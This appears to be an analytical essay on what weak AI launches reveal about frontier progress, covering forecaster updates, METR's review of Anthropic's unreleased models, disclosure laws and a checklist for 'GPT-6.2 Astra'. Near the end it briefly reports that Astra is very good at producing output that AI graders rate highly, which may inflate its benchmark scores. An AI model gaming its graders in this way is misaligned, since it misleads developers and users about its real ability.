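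Professional forecasters changed their estimates too. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI companies will reach the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They cited strong results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

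Part of this shift came from remeasuring old models, because the forecasters had switched to METR's new task suite. It gave GPT-5 a higher rating than before and early versions of GPT-4 a lower one, which made the trend steeper. GPT-5 had convinced many people that progress was slowing, but its results on these better tests became part of the case for shorter timelines.

Greenblatt also reversed his update, mostly in February 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises his estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. A footnote gives perhaps 26% under the strict definition he had used before, almost exactly where he had started in 2025. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, but he updated little because some models are bound to land above the trend. He updated more when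 Opus 4.6 also exceeded his expectations.

He had also seen agents complete software projects that would take a person months or years, provided that they could easily check their own work. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. He called this a key error. It concerned which tasks are easy for AI, and knowing what OpenAI had in reserve in August 2025 would not have corrected it.

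By August 2026 the forecasts had settled. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures forecasters, reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. The forecasters estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Their spring estimate was about 65%, but they had since dropped some old predictions from the comparison, so the increase may partly reflect that change.

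These events count heavily against the view that GPT-5 marked a general stall. Wiblin's verdict that it was on trend looks right, and progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been faster since September 2024 than before. Tangermann's *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* quotes Marcus's remark to *The New Yorker* that he didn't hear many companies say 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's. But by early February 2026, businesses and programmers were paying for Claude Code at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Marcus's narrower claim, that scale alone won't be enough, is harder to judge because developers combined larger models with reinforcement learning and tools.

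The reversals don't show that Greenblatt was wrong to lower his estimate in August 2025. He used the evidence he had, and much of what changed his mind in early 2026 didn't exist yet. Nothing has happened that could prove a 15% forecast for 2029 right or wrong. He and others changed their forecasts in 2026, and they could change them again.

A single case also does little to settle how much weight a weak launch deserves in general. Suppose that after a launch like GPT-5's, one analyst puts the chance that progress has slowed at 45% and another puts it at 20%. If progress then continues, the first analyst had given that outcome a 55% chance and the second 80%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only about 1.5. Someone who had trusted both equally should now give the second analyst a 59% chance of being right. About eight independent cases, all ending the same way, would be needed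 to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in the second analyst's favour.

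## Evidence that separates a cheap product from a stalled frontier

After GPT-5 launched, Altman said that OpenAI had better models, but nobody outside the company could check. Any executive can say this after a bad launch, so the claim is not evidence of a better model, and people who make it should have to say what would prove them wrong. The company gains if people believe it, because investors pay for expected progress and customers may wait for the next model instead of switching. Campaigners for tighter regulation also have a reason to repeat the claim, since a hidden and more powerful model makes their case more urgent.

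### What the cost explanation predicts

If a launch disappointed because the developer economized, the model should be cheap or fast at release and score noticeably better at maximum reasoning effort. The developer should also have a more expensive version that does better still, and should release something clearly stronger to customers within months, as new chips arrive or the bigger model gets cheaper to run.

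GPT-5 fits the pattern of a cheap product, rather than a stalled frontier, fairly well. Its price was low, its reasoning mode was much better than its fast default, OpenAI also sold a Pro version, and GPT-5.2 followed four months later. The low price is the weakest evidence, because a stalled developer may also compete on price.

A prediction that a better release is coming can't be proven wrong unless it has a deadline. Six months is generous, given that recent estimates of how far internal models are ahead of released ones run from a few weeks to a few months. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a developer has a much better model in-house. Suppose also that the chance of the developer releasing something clearly stronger within six months is 80% if it has such a model and 30% if it doesn't. A missed deadline should then cut the observer's confidence to 40%. A second missed deadline,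 if it is independent of the first, should cut it to 16%.

### Two models that cost doesn't excuse

GPT-4.5 was far too expensive to count as a cheap product. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists what OpenAI charged developers for the model at its February 2025 launch.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
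| o1 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 |

GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output, yet it handled the same kinds of input and the same length of text. A sceptic can reasonably say that OpenAI charged a price to match the size of its biggest model ever and still got a cool reception, so making models bigger had stopped being worthwhile. OpenAI's later decisions support this. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 to developers, both of which cost $2 for the input that cost $75 on GPT-4.5.

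The usual reply is that GPT-4.5 was on trend for pre-training. Its tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4 was half the previous step on a logarithmic scale, so people should have expected about half the improvement. It also had no reasoning training, although OpenAI hinted it might become the basis of a reasoning model, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That omission mattered a lot. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

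The reply is a good argument that the frontier had not stalled, because seven weeks after GPT-4.5 OpenAI released o3, which scored more than four points above o1 on the same index. But anyone who makes it has to accept the sceptic's narrower point that pre-training a bigger model had become a poor way to spend money unless the developer also taught the model to reason.

Llama 4 Behemoth is evidence that an unreleased model isn't necessarily better. Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. It had about two trillion parameters, far more than the Llama 4 models Meta had released. Meta said the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had just released, out of the comparison. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the launch because its engineers were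 struggling to improve the model enough. Developers hold back failures as well as breakthroughs, and outsiders can't always tell them apart.

Cases like these should get larger likelihood ratios than a cheap default model does, because they have fewer plausible explanations other than a slowdown. In the worked example, the ratio was 1.5 for a weak launch of a cost-optimized model and 8 for a weak launch of the developer's best. GPT-4.5 belongs between them, since its lack of reasoning training could also explain the weak launch and OpenAI had already demonstrated o3. If a model like it would disappoint 35% of the time when the frontier is advancing and 80% when it has slowed, the ratio is 2.3, which raises the chance of a slowdown from 30% to about 50%. The ratio for Behemoth is probably close to 8, but only on the question of whether Meta was keeping up, because Meta's rivals were still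 improving.

### Testing what is on sale

The easiest way to get better evidence than a launch's reception is to have the strongest model on sale tested independently at maximum effort. Such a test removes the effects of routers, default settings and the developer's choice of benchmarks. It doesn't cover models that the developer hasn't released, and it can go wrong in two other ways.

A test can become too easy to measure the best models. By July, the best models had outgrown METR's task suite. METR followed up in November with a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

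A launch can also look weak because the test covers the wrong work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. A reviewer who tried it only on code would have thought the launch was a failure.

Comparing several developers provides stronger evidence, because one company's decision to save money can't hold back its competitors. But Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration shows up mostly in programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train in those subjects because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

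An industry-wide trend can also mislead people about a single developer. In a comment posted after METR's assessment of Anthropic (discussed below), the pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top scores. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, so someone who watched the industry's best scores would have thought Anthropic was accelerating a year before it was.

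### Proofs that a computer can check

Solutions to open math problems avoid some of the weaknesses of benchmarks. When an AI proves something that mathematicians had failed to prove, it can't have copied the answer from its training data, and a computer can check every step. Such a proof is evidence about the internal frontier even if the model is unreleased, and it doesn't require trusting the developer's claims about quality.

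Solving a famous math problem doesn't show how fast the frontier is moving. A developer whose models had stopped improving might still solve one by spending far more on it or by giving the model better human help. Mathematics is also among the easiest subjects for computers to check, so a proof may be weak evidence of the quality of a model's legal advice. And companies announce successes more readily than failures. One solution from five attempts is much more impressive than one from five hundred, but outsiders often can't tell how many attempts were made.

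### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to internal data can answer the question more directly. The best public example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for 11 weeks, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

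METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), the main published support is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, where scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by 29 points a year since.

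In the same data, Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October but had not released, scored 178.6, while the released Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. At 29 points a year, that gap is about seven weeks of progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, between two earlier unreleased models and public models with the same dates. So Anthropic did have a better model internally, but on this measure its products were a good guide to what it had.

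The unreleased models also helped settle whether Anthropic's progress had sped up for good or had only jumped once, with Mythos. METR fitted both possibilities to Mythos 5 and earlier models, then used each fit to predict four later models. The predictions were off by 1.9 points assuming a lasting speed-up and by 3.9 points assuming a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump was a defensible explanation based on the public models alone, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay prefers a combination, a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, which also fits well.

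People disagree more about the cause. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and says the change is visible in the ordinary public index without any internal models. The cause matters for forecasts because the gains from one new training method may run out, while help from AI could keep growing. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for favouring the AI explanation are among the things the public can't read.

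Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes a table of predicted scores for a future model, which someone worried about a stall would want to see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked only from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models. If Anthropic's benchmarks overstate its models' abilities, METR's estimate could contain the same error. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up on the index was only 1.4 times.

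Anthropic had an interest in appearing to progress quickly, because it expected to go public two weeks later. But its earlier public statements had understated its progress. According to Brinsa, the public version of its August risk report said AI was not yet doubling the speed of research, while the private version called it plausible that the speedup was already greater than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to exaggerate its hidden progress, it would have published the private version.

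Even with the redactions, METR's assessment is far stronger evidence than any launch. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to reach this conclusion if progress at Anthropic's frontier had held steady or sped up as it was if progress had slowed. Someone who put the chance of a slowdown at Anthropic at 45% after a weak launch, as in the worked example, should then lower it to about 8%. The assessment should change estimates for OpenAI or Google much less.

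### What the law requires developers to report

METR could look only because Anthropic invited it. Laws can require every large developer to report on its internal models, which would be better, but current laws produce little that an outsider can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares American and European rules as of January 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further than most by requiring large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions.

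Kwon and Casper find several gaps in the two laws. Both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. Developers also decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. A company could assess a model in January, retrain it a little every day in February, and have a much stronger model by March without making any single change it considered important. The state gets summaries instead of test results, and neither law gives it an independent way to check them. Developers must publish transparency reports only when they offer a model to someone else. The European Union's code of practice similarly ties the most detailed model reports to putting a model on the market.

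These laws cover catastrophic risk, so a company could have a far better model for accounting or medicine without having to disclose it. To judge a weak launch, an outsider would need only the date most employees got access to each new model and the model's score on a common index. METR used such dates to place Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as its public ones. If every developer published both, even six months late, anyone could calculate the internal lead, and executives would find it much harder to claim a lead they didn't have.

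### Discounting impressive demonstrations

If a weak product is discounted because it ran on little computing power, an impressive demonstration that used an enormous amount must be discounted too. OpenAI's o3 preview and Navier–Stokes proof both used more computing power than almost any customer would pay for. Wildeford, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, estimates the AI companies' advantage in compute at something like 10,000 times.

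Suppose a model scores 90% in a demonstration that uses 10,000 times the compute a customer gets, and each tenfold increase in compute adds eight points. Four such increases account for 32 points, so the customer would get 58%. A few months later, the developer could announce 98% with the same model by using ten times as much compute as in the demonstration.

The demonstration still sets a lower bound on what the developer can do. Comparing it with another demonstration gives evidence of progress only if both used similar amounts of compute or the developer publishes how much each one used.

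### A checklist for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The early reviews were poor. Wright (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* that OpenAI had needed to wow users and had done the opposite. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 tried the model and thought the criticism a little unfair, in *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评* (2026). Six questions help sort out what the launch implies.

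| Question | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Is it cheaper or faster than the model it replaces? | Yes. OpenAI reports less than a third of the cost per task on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional jobs |
| Do independent tests show a strong model? | Mostly. First on GDPx and second on Artificial Analysis's main index, but no gain on its coding index |
| Does the developer sell something stronger at a higher price? | No. OpenAI presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects |
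| Are competitors still improving? | Yes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's main index |
| Has an outsider examined the internal models? | METR's assessment covered Anthropic, not OpenAI |
| Has a clearly better model followed within six months? | Too early to say. The deadline is 17 May 2027 |

The evidence only partly supports the cost explanation. Astra is cheap for what it does, but it is also OpenAI's flagship, so a small default model can't explain the complaints. Those were mostly about behaviour. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

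The scores may overstate the model's ability, since Mowshowitz also finds Astra very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly. The flat coding score is less worrying than it looks, because eleven weeks of normal progress is too little to measure reliably.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a reception this bad had a 70% chance if OpenAI's frontier had slowed and a 50% chance if it was keeping its pace. Suppose the independent scores had a 35% chance if it had slowed and a 60% chance if it was keeping its pace. If we treat the reception and the scores as independent of each other, the combined likelihood ratio for a slowdown is about 0.8, and the chance of a slowdown falls from 30% to 26%. For a reader who thinks the benchmarks are too inflated to use, the reception alone raises the chance from 30% to about 38%.
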